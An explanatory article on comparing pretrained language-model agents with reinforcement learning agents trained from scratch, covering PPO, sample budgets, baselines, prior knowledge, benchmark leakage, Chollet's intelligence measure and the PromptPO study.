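# Comparing pretrained language agents with reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch

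## Two kinds of agent and what each brings to a test

In AI research, an agent is a program that observes an environment, such as a video game or a simulated household, and chooses actions in it. Researchers build agents for the same environments in two different ways. A from-scratch reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, start at random values. It learns only from the rewards it collects in the test environment. A language agent is a pretrained large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with the software that lets the model act. "Pretrained" means that the model learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, before its first action in the environment.

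Papers often set one against the other and report that the language agent reached the RL agent's score with a tiny fraction of the practice. To see what goes into such a result, picture both agents in a small invented game:

```
#########
#A..#...#
#...#...#
#.K.D...#
#...#..G#
#########
```

A marks the agent, K a key, D a locked door, G the goal and # a wall. The agent has six actions. It can move up, down, left or right, pick up whatever is on its square, or open a door next to it, which requires the key. An episode, or one play of the game, ends when the agent reaches G or after 200 actions. The agent gets a reward for reaching G but none for picking up the key or opening the door. The game is a simplified version of DoorKey, a standard test from the MiniGrid collection of grid games for reinforcement learning research.

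### How an RL agent learns the game

At every moment the game is in some state, which includes where the agent stands, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. The agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which may be zero. This exchange is one environment step, the usual unit for measuring practice. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

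The aim is a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, a software library for exploration methods, give the standard formula:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The sum in brackets is the return, E means the average over many episodes, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Many environments also give larger rewards for finishing sooner. The DoorKey formula in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so in the invented game a perfect run of 11 steps would earn 0.95 and an inefficient one of 150 steps about 0.33.

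The most common way to train such a policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between playing and adjusting. In the settings they used for Atari video games, eight copies of the current policy each play 128 steps, which makes a batch of 1,024. For every action in the batch, the algorithm then works out whether things went better or worse than expected. That requires an expectation, so the agent also learns a value estimate V(s), its prediction of the return from state s onwards. The surprise at a single step is

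δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

and the advantage of an action is a weighted sum of the surprises from that step on. Training shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less.

The word "proximal" refers to a limit on how far one batch can move the policy. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of whichever is smaller, ρ × A or the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a 10% chance earns no further credit once its chance passes 12%. The limit matters because a batch produced by the old policy is poor evidence about a very different one. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best result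 1. The agent makes a few passes over each batch, then discards it and plays a new one. Ten million steps of Atari amount to nearly 10,000 such rounds.

In the key-and-door game, the untrained agent gives each of the six actions roughly the same chance. The shortest solution takes 11 steps and can be played in 9 ways, so the chance of playing it at random is about one in 40 million. Random play over 200 steps succeeds far more often, since most wasted moves do no harm. But every reward is zero until the first success, so PPO has no basis for favoring good moves over bad ones.

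After a few lucky episodes the value estimates begin to rise, first for squares near the goal, then for states with the door open, then for states where the agent holds the key. Suppose V has reached 0.4 with the key and 0.1 without it. Picking up the key now gives δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.1, or about 0.3, so the agent becomes more likely to fetch the key even though doing so earns no reward in the game. The agent has learned a set of numbers about this game, and they would be of little use in a game with a different map and different pictures.

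Learning from scratch takes a lot of practice even on tiny maps. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), PPO usually needs roughly 500,000 steps on a 6×6 DoorKey grid. In the paper's own 30,000-step pilot, PPO solved 28% of episodes, with an uncertainty range from 5% to 65% over three training runs. The method can fail altogether when rewards are distant. After 10 million steps, Schulman and colleagues' agent scored 20.7 out of a possible 21 at Pong but a negligible 42 points at Montezuma's Revenge, a game of keys, ladders and doors where rewards are rare.

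### How a language agent plays it

A language model produces text, so it needs a harness to connect it to the game. The harness is the software around the model that supplies observations, memory, tools and instructions and carries out the model's actions. The loop is the same as before, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as reinforcement learning with the language model in place of the policy.

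On each turn the harness converts the state into text or an image and sends it to the model with the instructions. The model writes its reasoning and names an action. The harness extracts the action, performs it in the game and sends back the result. Alternating written reasoning with actions became standard practice after *ReAct* (2022), which tested the idea on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model solved 71% of the tasks with the best prompt of this kind, against 45% with the best actions-only prompt. Under an ALFWorld prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the model must answer with one line of thought and one line of action, copied exactly from a list of available moves. The harness appends each turn to a history that the model rereads before its next move. In video games the input is often a picture of the screen, and the agents that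 *SpeedrunBench* (2026) reviews return either one action or a short run of actions for each picture.

A pretrained language agent's weights usually stay fixed during play, so whatever it finds out exists only as text in its history. When that text grows too long, the harness can have it summarised or store old turns in a database for later retrieval. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, describes both techniques, as well as a growing practice of applying reinforcement learning to the language model itself, so that training starts from the pretrained model instead of a random policy. A language model can also write a program that plays the game instead of choosing each move itself. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLM’s sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, had a model write such a program in Python, ran it, reported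 the score to the model and asked for a better program.

A language agent given the map above, with a note that K is a key, D a locked door and G the goal, would probably reason that the door is in the way, that the key should open it, and that the key is two rows down and one column to the right. It would then walk to the key, pick it up, open the door and reach G on its first attempt, perhaps with a few wasted steps. The agent wasn't told that keys open doors, but it had in effect read this thousands of times in its training text.

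A language model can fail because it miscounts squares or loses track of what it has already tried. Berseth (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on *Agentick*, a set of 37 small grid tasks for both kinds of agent. The model received each state as a map made of characters, with no practice and no memory of earlier turns. It solved 49% of episodes at the easiest setting and 19% at the hardest. GPT-5 mini is the economy model of its family, so these figures understate what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

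### What can distort the comparison

A language agent might solve the key-and-door game in 14 steps while the RL agent needs 300,000. Comparing these numbers can mislead even if both are correct, because the two agents differ in the practice allowed, the strength of the baseline, prior knowledge, exposure to leaked solutions and the interface.

At a limit of 14 steps the RL agent still plays at random, but after a few million it plays this game almost perfectly. The sample budget, the number of environment steps an agent may use before or during scoring, can therefore decide the result in advance. Berseth trained a separate PPO agent for each of 148 combinations of task and difficulty, and scored all agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a strong hand-written program. PPO averaged 0.226 after 500,000 steps per agent and 0.287 after 2 million, against 0.309 for GPT-5 mini with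 no practice. On the five tasks that involve other moving characters, however, the PPO agents trained for 2 million steps scored 0.432 and GPT-5 mini 0.150. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their own comparison of this type "intentionally asymmetric", and whether that asymmetry is legitimate is disputed.

**Baseline.** A baseline is the agent or score that a new result is compared with, and reinforcement learning baselines can be weak or strong. On an 8×8 DoorKey grid, limited to 1 million steps, Yuan and colleagues got a return of 0.22 from plain PPO and 0.95 from PPO with RE3, which adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A language agent that scored 0.7 would easily beat plain PPO but clearly lose to PPO with RE3. Implementations of the same method can also perform differently. Earlier published code for RND, another exploration bonus, had scored 0 on this test, while Yuan and colleagues'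 version scored 0.82.

**Prior knowledge** is everything an agent brings to a task before its first step, whether from training data, design or instructions. An experiment on people shows how much it can help. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, had 120 people play a platform game with a key and a door, and nearly all of them went to the key first. When another 120 played the same game with every object redrawn as a plain coloured block, only 42 reached the key before the door, and the average time to finish rose from 1.8 minutes to 4.3. In a simpler game, an RL agent with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million actions whether or not the pictures were meaningful. The invented game can be changed in the same way by printing the key as Q and the door as Z, without explanation. This removes the language agent's hint but doesn't affect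 the RL agent's learning.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues built a game with a visible princess and hidden rewards. People walked straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. Prior knowledge also helps less when a task has little connection to everyday experience. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, finds that conventional RL agents excel in operations research, the physical sciences and complex strategy games, where good policies are often unintuitive and an agent has to search for them.

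**Leakage** is the presence, in training data or in what the agent is given, of information that solves the particular test. It differs from general knowledge, such as that keys open doors, which is useful in many games. For example, a model could know that the key in one game is two rows down if a web page in its training data contained the map and its solution. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill audited the programs their model wrote, they found that one contained a maze layout from the test's public documentation, and they replaced the maze with one of their own design.

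Instructions can also give away the solution. In *MIRA* (2026), the prompt for a modified DoorKey game states that the agent must pick up the yellow key, use it on the yellow door and then go to the green goal, and that the other objects are distractions. This hint is a legitimate part of *MIRA*'s design, which uses a language model to guide an RL agent. In a comparison between the two kinds of agent, it would give the language agent the entire plan.

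**Interface.** The two kinds of agent may receive different information about the same game. BabyAI, a MiniGrid-based environment, originally showed its agent only part of the grid. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a version for language models, lists the coordinates of every object and explains the rules in text, which removes the need to explore. In Berseth's tests, PPO received small grey images and had to learn to recognise a key, while the language models received maps with a legend. The harness also affects scores. A prompt that asked for brief reasoning before each action multiplied the scores of small models by three to ten.

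### "From scratch" still includes human choices

An agent that starts with random weights can still have built-in knowledge, because people choose its network, reward and settings, and each choice can carry information about the task.

The network is the least obvious place where designers build in assumptions. When Dubey and colleagues redrew their simpler game so that platforms and ladders no longer resembled one another, their RL agent needed nearly twice as many steps. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so treats things that look alike as alike. This design gave the agent a useful assumption about games before it had seen one.

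The reward can also give the RL agent information about how to solve the task. After 500,000 steps of practice, Berseth's PPO agents scored 0.226 when they were also rewarded for intermediate progress and 0.074 when the reward came only at the end. In the invented game, a designer who adds a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key tells the RL agent that the key is worth picking up, which the language agent guessed from the word "key".

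An agent trained from scratch also depends on settings that people choose. Schulman and colleagues used one set for robots and another for Atari, with different batch sizes, learning rates and clipping limits. They picked the robots' clipping limit by trying several values on the same seven tasks that produced the scores, and the steps in a learning curve don't include that search. The paper lists the chosen settings in tables at the back, but no such table exists for what a language model absorbed from its training text.

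## What the comparison is meant to show

The importance of that missing list depends on what the comparison is for. In the key-and-door game, the language agent finished in 14 steps and the RL agent needed 300,000. An engineer may use those numbers to decide which system to use today. A researcher may want to know which system learns better from little experience, and a forecaster may want to know what future systems will be able to do. These numbers can be reasonable evidence for the engineer's decision but poor evidence on the researcher's question.

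If the solution had leaked into the model's training text, the language agent's 14 steps would reflect recall and hardly any learning. That would ruin the result for the researcher, but an engineer who only has to get through this one door could ignore it. The engineer does have to consider how long each step takes. In a fast simulator, the RL agent's 300,000 steps may take minutes, which makes it a perfectly good choice. On a machine that performs one action per second, they take about three and a half days.

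Most engineers, though, use the benchmark game as a stand-in for a problem of their own, such as a warehouse or a heating system, that has no published solution. A leaked solution to the game can therefore mislead the engineer too, unless the real job also comes with a guide. The forecaster needs to know how each agent's score changes as models improve and training budgets grow, which a single pair of scores can't show.

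### Why compare unequal agents at all

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill give two reasons for their "intentionally asymmetric" comparison. First, they want to find out how far pretraining can replace interaction with the environment, which they couldn't measure if both agents had the same prior knowledge. Second, in practice, someone with a control problem can choose either method and has no reason to handicap one of them. Using the pretrained agent also avoids most of the design choices that RL requires, since the agent needs little more than a description of the problem in code.

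This is a good defence of the comparison as advice to an engineer, but the engineer has more than two options. They could also continue training an existing RL agent, or use a language model to guide an RL agent. An agent trained from scratch is the natural baseline for measuring how much pretraining helps, though it may not be the strongest alternative available.

Some of Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's evidence does bear on learning. They generated grid worlds at random, so the model can't have read the solutions, and it still matched the RL agents on them. It wrote programs that estimated the effect of each action from earlier play and then planned a route with textbook methods such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. They suggest that the model's advantage there was prior knowledge of how to optimise, and that it had little or no prior knowledge of the environment. Whether a researcher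 should discount that advantage as a head start or credit it as part of the ability to learn depends on what "learning better" means.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

The best-known attempt to make this precise comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" skill at a known task with unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data, and that neither purchase shows intelligence. This counts against both kinds of agent, since the language agent relies on the prior knowledge and the from-scratch RL agent on the data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

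I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD ÷ (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. Someone has to choose which tasks matter, and Chollet would choose those that matter to people.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one particular sequence of situations and feedback during training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that succeeds in half of its training runs loses about half the credit.
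- GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

The last three are amounts of information. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x, and H(x | y) the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it gets y for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that solves the task to level θ. Then:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | system at the start)] ÷ H(Sol)

E = Σ over steps of [H(Sol | system now) − H(Sol | system now, new data)] ÷ H(Sol)

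GD = H(Sol | training solution, system at the start) ÷ H(Sol)

P is the share of the solution that the system already contains before its first step, from 0 to 1. E adds up the relevant information that each step offers and the system does not yet have. Steps that reveal nothing useful add nothing, and information that the system fails to learn counts again each time it appears. E therefore differs from the number of environment steps, and it has no upper limit. The "training solution" in GD is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations, so GD measures how much is still missing when the system faces new ones.

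The key-and-door game has a single fixed map, so a memorised list of 11 moves solves it perfectly in both training and testing. Generalisation difficulty (GD) is therefore zero, and both agents get an intelligence score of zero however few steps they used. The score can be nonzero only if the testers use maps the agents did not practise on.

Suppose they do, and suppose that Sol is 1,000 bits long (all the numbers here are invented). The language model's weights supply 800 bits, so P is 0.8, and play supplies the other 200, so E is 0.2. If new maps would still require 100 bits beyond the training solution and the original weights, GD is 0.1 and the result is 0.1 ÷ 1.0 = 0.1. The RL agent's network supplies only 50 bits, and the agent receives 2,950 bits of relevant information during training, most of it repeated, so P + E is 3.0. With a GD of 0.3, its result is also 0.1, although it used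 about 20,000 times as many steps. If the language model's weights held another 50 bits of the solution, including half of what new maps require, its GD would fall to 0.05 and its result would halve.

Nobody can fill in these numbers for a real language model. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. A researcher can only find a short one, which gives an upper bound on the shortest length. P also depends on what the weights contain, whether or not the model uses it, and Chollet notes that the system need not be able to produce the solution itself. Asking a model what it knows about a game can therefore miss some of its priors, because a model that fails to describe the game may still play better for having read about it.

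Chollet calls a full measurement of prior knowledge "generally impractical" and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are sufficiently similar. A pretrained language model and a randomly initialised network have very different priors. His later benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), avoids the problem by using unfamiliar games that require only basic notions such as objects and geometry, and by counting the actions a system takes.

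The planning algorithms that Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's model wrote are hard to classify in this framework. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a fair test must control for, from assumptions about how to learn, which he regards as part of intelligence. Knowing Dijkstra's algorithm could count as either, and he concedes that the boundary is partly subjective. The formula doesn't separate the two, because P includes everything in the starting system that shortens the solution.

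Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers the definition as a useful one among several. An engineer can reject it without losing anything, since engineers want a system that already knows the job.

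### The case for learning without human data

The forecaster worries instead that prior knowledge may limit an agent later on. The standard example comes from the board game Go. The program AlphaGo learned by studying games between people, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts. In 2017 DeepMind presented a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, learned only from games against itself and became stronger than the original. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess.

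The history of Go programs shows that human examples weren't needed to reach the highest level of play. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times without risk, so the result concerns what an agent can reach with almost unlimited practice. It doesn't show that an agent without human examples learns better from little experience.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, extend the argument well beyond games. They claim that the most useful human data is running out, and that new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from it. They also argue that if an expert rates an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They propose rewarding agents for measured consequences,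 such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, and letting them learn from a long stream of their own actions. They imagine an agent trained on the human reasoning of 1,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in theistic terms and could be corrected only by experiments on the real world.

The ceiling they describe applies to imitation on its own. A language model that goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining, with rewards for answers that a computer can check, is already partly outside it. Their leading example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, also combines the two methods. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after starting from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generating 100 million more by trial and error. They also count an agent with fixed weights as a reinforcement learner if it adapts through the text in its context.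 Their case for far more learning from experience is therefore compatible with starting from a pretrained model.

Silver's company seems to be taking a harder line. Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver launched in London in 2026 after leaving DeepMind, is building a system with "No pre-training. No imitation", according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. In June it chose Google Cloud for its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, and by September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. So far the company has mostly made public its funding, computing and hiring. A forecaster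 can conclude from this that experienced people and large investors take the approach seriously, but has no score to compare with a language agent's.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill share part of the worry. They accept that the human habits built into language models may keep their method from going far beyond human ability, but they think the method is still useful because many problems don't require more than that.

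### The case against starting from zero

Some reinforcement learning researchers consider random weights a poor default starting point. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, point out that large projects rarely train from scratch. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 trained for ten months while its code and network kept changing, and its developers transferred the old weights to each new version because restarting would have been too expensive. AlphaGo's initial policy was trained to imitate human games. Training from scratch also excludes researchers with small budgets, since Agarwal and colleagues estimate that reproducing AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, would cost several million dollars.

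"Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning" proposes routinely reusing earlier agents and tests how to do it on ten Atari games. The teacher was an agent that had trained for 400 million frames of each game. The student, a new network, had only 10 million. In the paper's method, QDagger, the student first trains on recorded play from the teacher. It then plays the game itself, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's policy that shrinks to zero after 6 million frames. The student overtook the teacher within its 10 million frames, while a similar agent starting from random weights reached about 39% of the teacher's score.

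The shrinking penalty mattered. In another experiment with a more powerful student, one version only imitated the teacher and ended up about as good as the teacher. Another kept a constant penalty while also learning on its own, and it improved somewhat and then stalled. The version with the shrinking penalty kept improving. These results show, on a small scale, the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe and a way to get past it while keeping the head start.

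For the engineer, these results confirm that an RL agent trained from scratch can be a weak baseline. When Agarwal and colleagues trained agents from scratch to steer balloons in the stratosphere, none matched an existing controller that had trained for 40 days in a more complex simulator. Training that controller further gave the best result. The researchers suspect the controller did better because its earlier training was broader. A language model's pretraining complicates comparisons in the same way.

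They set a stricter rule for researchers. A fair comparison of two methods for reusing earlier work must give both methods the same earlier work, including the same teacher and the same recorded data. Applied to language agents, the rule would allow a comparison between prompting a model and training that same model by reinforcement learning in the environment. It would not allow anyone to attribute a difference in performance to a better learning method when one agent started with a pretrained model and the other with random weights.

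Rankings can also reverse when the starting point changes. The DrQ algorithm beat Rainbow when both trained briefly from random weights, but Rainbow won when both learned with the help of a teacher. Rainbow also won when both trained longer from scratch, so a forecast based only on the short runs would have been wrong.

### Is pretraining like evolution or upbringing?

A common reply to the objection that pretraining gives language agents an unfair advantage is that people don't start from scratch either. Someone who picks up a new video game has a brain shaped by evolution and years of childhood, and we don't usually call it unfair when they learn quickly. If pretraining is the model's equivalent of that history, then the RL agent trained from scratch is the only one of the three without it.

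The No Free Lunch theorem implies that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method beats any other. A learner that does well in our world must therefore begin with assumptions that suit that world. Chollet accordingly attributes people's ability to learn fast to their inborn assumptions. Evolution and pretraining also both provide earlier learning that every later task can reuse.

The comparison between pretraining and evolution fails because they pass on different kinds of knowledge. Chollet argues that evolution can pass on very little through the genes, and only what affected survival and stayed true over long periods. He follows a theory in developmental psychology that lists four kinds of inborn knowledge, about objects, purposeful agents, small numbers and basic geometry, much of which other primates share. A pretrained model can learn the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge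 from a web page written last year, and this kind of leakage has no counterpart in evolution.

Evolution also gives babies reflexes that language models don't get from text, such as grasping and steadying their eyes when the head moves. This difference may help explain where Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's method failed. It did well on simulated robot arms when its programs chose where the hand should move, but did worse than RL on simulated bodies when the programs had to set the turning force at each joint. People have written far more about reaching for objects than about how much force to apply at the elbow.

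Upbringing is a closer match to pretraining, since a child also absorbs specific facts and may well have read a walkthrough. But children learn largely by acting. Silver and Sutton stress that people and other animals live in one continuous stream of actions and observations, and carry what they learn from one year to the next. Even conversation reaches them through the same senses as everything else. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained on records of what people did and wrote.

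What people learn in childhood confounds comparisons with machines, just as pretraining does. Chollet would therefore exclude language, learned symbols and familiar games from these comparisons, so that only inborn knowledge counts. An RL agent with random weights would still be at a disadvantage, because some of its millions of training steps go into learning from rewards that the screen contains objects, which a human player has known since infancy.

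## Counting experience: steps, trials, tokens and money

Researchers can count how much an agent practices in the test itself, but not everything it learned beforehand, just as they can time a person playing a new game but not quantify what that person learned in infancy. They measure this practice in several units, and the choice matters. A language agent can use very few environment steps but cost a lot of money, while an RL agent trained in a fast simulator often uses many steps but costs little.

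### Steps, frames and hours

Many published results come from games for the Atari 2600, a home console whose screen changes 60 times a second. Researchers usually let the agent choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between. One environment step is then four frames, or a fifteenth of a second. Some papers report the amount of training in steps and others in frames, so a reader who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of four.

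The best-known small budget comes from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019). The agent took 102,400 steps in each of 26 games, which is 409,600 frames or 114 minutes of play per game. Later researchers rounded this to 100,000 steps and call the test Atari 100k. The older standard is 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames per second.

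| Practice | Steps | Frames | Time at 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of an hour of human play | 13,500 | 54,000 | 15 minutes |
| Atari 100k | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.85 hours |
| The PPO agents of Schulman and colleagues | 10 million | 40 million | 185 hours |
| The older Atari standard | 50 million | 200 million | 926 hours |
| The largest Atari training runs | 25 billion | 100 billion | 53 years |

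The time in the last row is longer than the games had existed in 2021, when *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* made the same conversion, so no human record holder could have played that much. The first row is only an equivalent, since a person can press a button at any frame.

Steps convert this neatly into hours only in Atari. In the key-and-door game, they don't correspond to any amount of time. In a simulated diabetes task that Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill use, the agent sets an insulin dose every five minutes for 20 days, so an episode takes 5,760 steps. Ten episodes take 57,600 steps, which is few by Atari standards but would be 200 days of treatment for a real patient. A budget of "ten trials" therefore means almost nothing until the reader knows how long a trial lasts.

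### How much more the machines practised

The argument about unequal practice is older than language agents. In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned from screen pixels to predict how much reward each action would eventually bring. It reached human-level scores or better on 29 of 49 Atari games. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, pointed out that the professional player who supplied the human scores had practised each game for about two hours. DQN had trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 926 hours of play, which is almost 500 times as much. It also replayed each frame from memory about eight more times, which the 926 hours don't include.

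They used the game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, to show what the ratio leaves out. DQN ended with less than 10% of the professional's score. An improved version scored below 3.5% after two hours, 19% after 116 hours, 46% after 231 hours and eventually 83%. Random play earns about 1.5%, so after two hours, which was all the practice the professional had, the agent had barely begun to learn. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both then beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of playing.

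*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) has better data than a sample of two researchers. In the study, 127 people each spent at least 15 minutes playing one of four games that were new to them, with no instructions except which keys to use. They did better than random play within the first minute. In three of the games they reached the professional's level within 15 minutes, and in all four they took only a few minutes to pass the score that an improved DQN reached after 115 hours. After 920 hours, however, the DQN beat people at two of the four. The researchers chose the games to give this even split, so the result doesn't show how often machines win in general, but it does show that the ranking of the same two learners can reverse when the training budget changes.

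Tsividis and colleagues call the comparison with the less trained agents unfair, because people arrive with a working visual system and the network has to learn to see. A reviewer of the Frostbite argument went further and said that people and DQN were solving different tasks, since people come with years of related experience and DQN "is starting completely from scratch". Lake and colleagues agreed, but replied that this experience is why people learn so quickly, and that machines should also bring rich prior knowledge to new problems. Today, their reply is a fairly good argument for building language agents.

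Some prior knowledge can be measured in practice time. When Tsividis and colleagues let people read Frostbite's instruction manual first, the average score in the first episode rose from 356 to 1,848, a score other players reached after about five minutes of play. DQN could not have used the manual because it can't process text.

An agent can learn at human speed without a language model, though. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent built with human-like assumptions about how games work. It explores to build a model of the game and uses the model to plan. On 90 Atari-style games it learned about as fast as people, within minutes of play. DQN and its relatives thus need long training partly because they start with so few assumptions.

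### How the budget picks the winner

Imagine a graph with environment steps along the bottom and the score up the side. A language agent with fixed weights and no practice appears as a flat line, because its zero-shot score is the same whatever budget the other agent gets. The RL agent appears as a curve that starts near zero, rises and levels off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language agent scores 0.60 and the RL agent's score after n million steps is

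S(n) = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−n/2))

After 100,000 steps the RL agent scores 0.05, far below the language agent. It scores 0.37 after 1 million steps, matches the language agent after 2 million, and far exceeds it after 10 million, with a score of 0.94. A paper can therefore correctly report that the language agent is far ahead if the RL agent's training stops at 1 million steps, or far behind if it stops at 10 million.

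Steps to match is the number of steps at which the curve reaches the flat line, here 2 million. It is more informative than a score at one arbitrary budget, and Kaiser and colleagues used the same idea before language agents existed. Their agent, SimPLe, learned to predict a game's next frames and then practised in the simulated game. For each game, they plotted how many real steps two other algorithms needed to match SimPLe's score after 100,000 steps. Rainbow, a much improved DQN, needed at least twice as many steps on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway, a road-crossing game.

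Near the top of the RL curve, a small change in the language agent's score produces a large change in the number of steps the RL agent needs to match it. On the invented curve, raising the score from 0.50 to 0.60 increases that number from 1.5 million to 2 million, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.94 increases it from 5.9 million to 9.1 million. At 0.96 the RL agent never catches up, so the number is infinite. A claim of "a hundred times fewer steps" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the language agent's score and whether the RL agent was still improving.

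Learning curves cross in practice too. SimPLe's lead over PPO had disappeared by 500,000 steps. Its lead over Rainbow was also partly due to tuning, since Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for 1 million steps. When other researchers retuned Rainbow for small budgets, each method won 13 of the 26 games. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) criticises the assumption behind such comparisons, that the best algorithm with plenty of data will also be the best with little. In its experiments, the ranking of the algorithms at fewer than 1,000 episodes was the exact reverse of their ranking at 500,000.

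Comparing agents' scores after the same number of steps is useful when steps are scarce, as they are for an engineer with one fragile robot. Comparing scores at convergence, where the learning curve has levelled off, is useful for someone with a fast simulator and plenty of time. A forecaster needs the whole curve. An engineer with a fixed budget in dollars needs to compare scores at equal cost, which requires more information than step counts.

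### Prompted Policy Optimization

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's study compares the agents both at equal steps and after full training. In their method, Prompted Policy Optimization (PromptPO), a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes programs that play the game. The model receives Python code that describes what the agent observes, which actions it has and how the reward works, but no description of how actions change the environment.

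The model first writes a small program that computes summary statistics for each episode. It then writes ten candidate policies, and each one plays in the environment. The harness reports the best performer's returns to the model, which writes three or four sentences comparing this policy with earlier ones. The model reads those comments, along with the best policies from all previous rounds, and writes ten new candidates. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.

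The PromptPO experiments covered 19 environments, with three runs in each using different random seeds. For most environments, the baseline was the best of several standard RL algorithms. PromptPO matched or beat the baseline in 15 of the 19. It needed fewer environment steps in 14, and less than a tenth as many in 11.

PromptPO's four losses were all on tasks with joint-by-joint control in the MuJoCo physics simulator, namely the hopping robot, the four-legged robot, the running robot and the balancing pole. It matched RL on a swimming robot, but needed many more steps. On the four robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, it usually found its best program after one or a few rounds. In a simulated pandemic, where the policy chooses lockdown levels, it was more than 60 times as efficient as PPO. It also beat PPO's final score at insulin dosing and at merging cars onto a highway, although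 training PPO for longer might narrow those two gaps.

Five of the environments, called NoiseWorld, are randomly generated 10×10 grids. The agent starts in the top left corner, loses 1 point per step and gets 1,000 for reaching the bottom right corner within 100 steps. Some cells are walls. Some hold the agent in place with a certain probability, some send it back to the start, and some end the episode with a loss of 1,000. The model sees the number in each cell but isn't told what the numbers mean.

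On three of the grids, both PromptPO and RL came close to the best possible score. PromptPO found its best program in the first round, before any feedback, which the researchers attribute to the variety among the ten candidates. If each candidate played one full episode, that round used at most 1,000 steps.

The other two grids contain a version of the key-and-door problem, in which reaching the goal gives no reward unless the agent has first visited two special cells in order. Both PromptPO and RL failed. The model solved the problem once the researchers told it that the two cells mattered. Without that hint, the cells were meaningless numbers to the model.

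The 15 environments where PromptPO did as well as RL and the 14 where it was more efficient both include the two where both methods failed. Without those two, PromptPO did as well as or better than RL on 13 environments.

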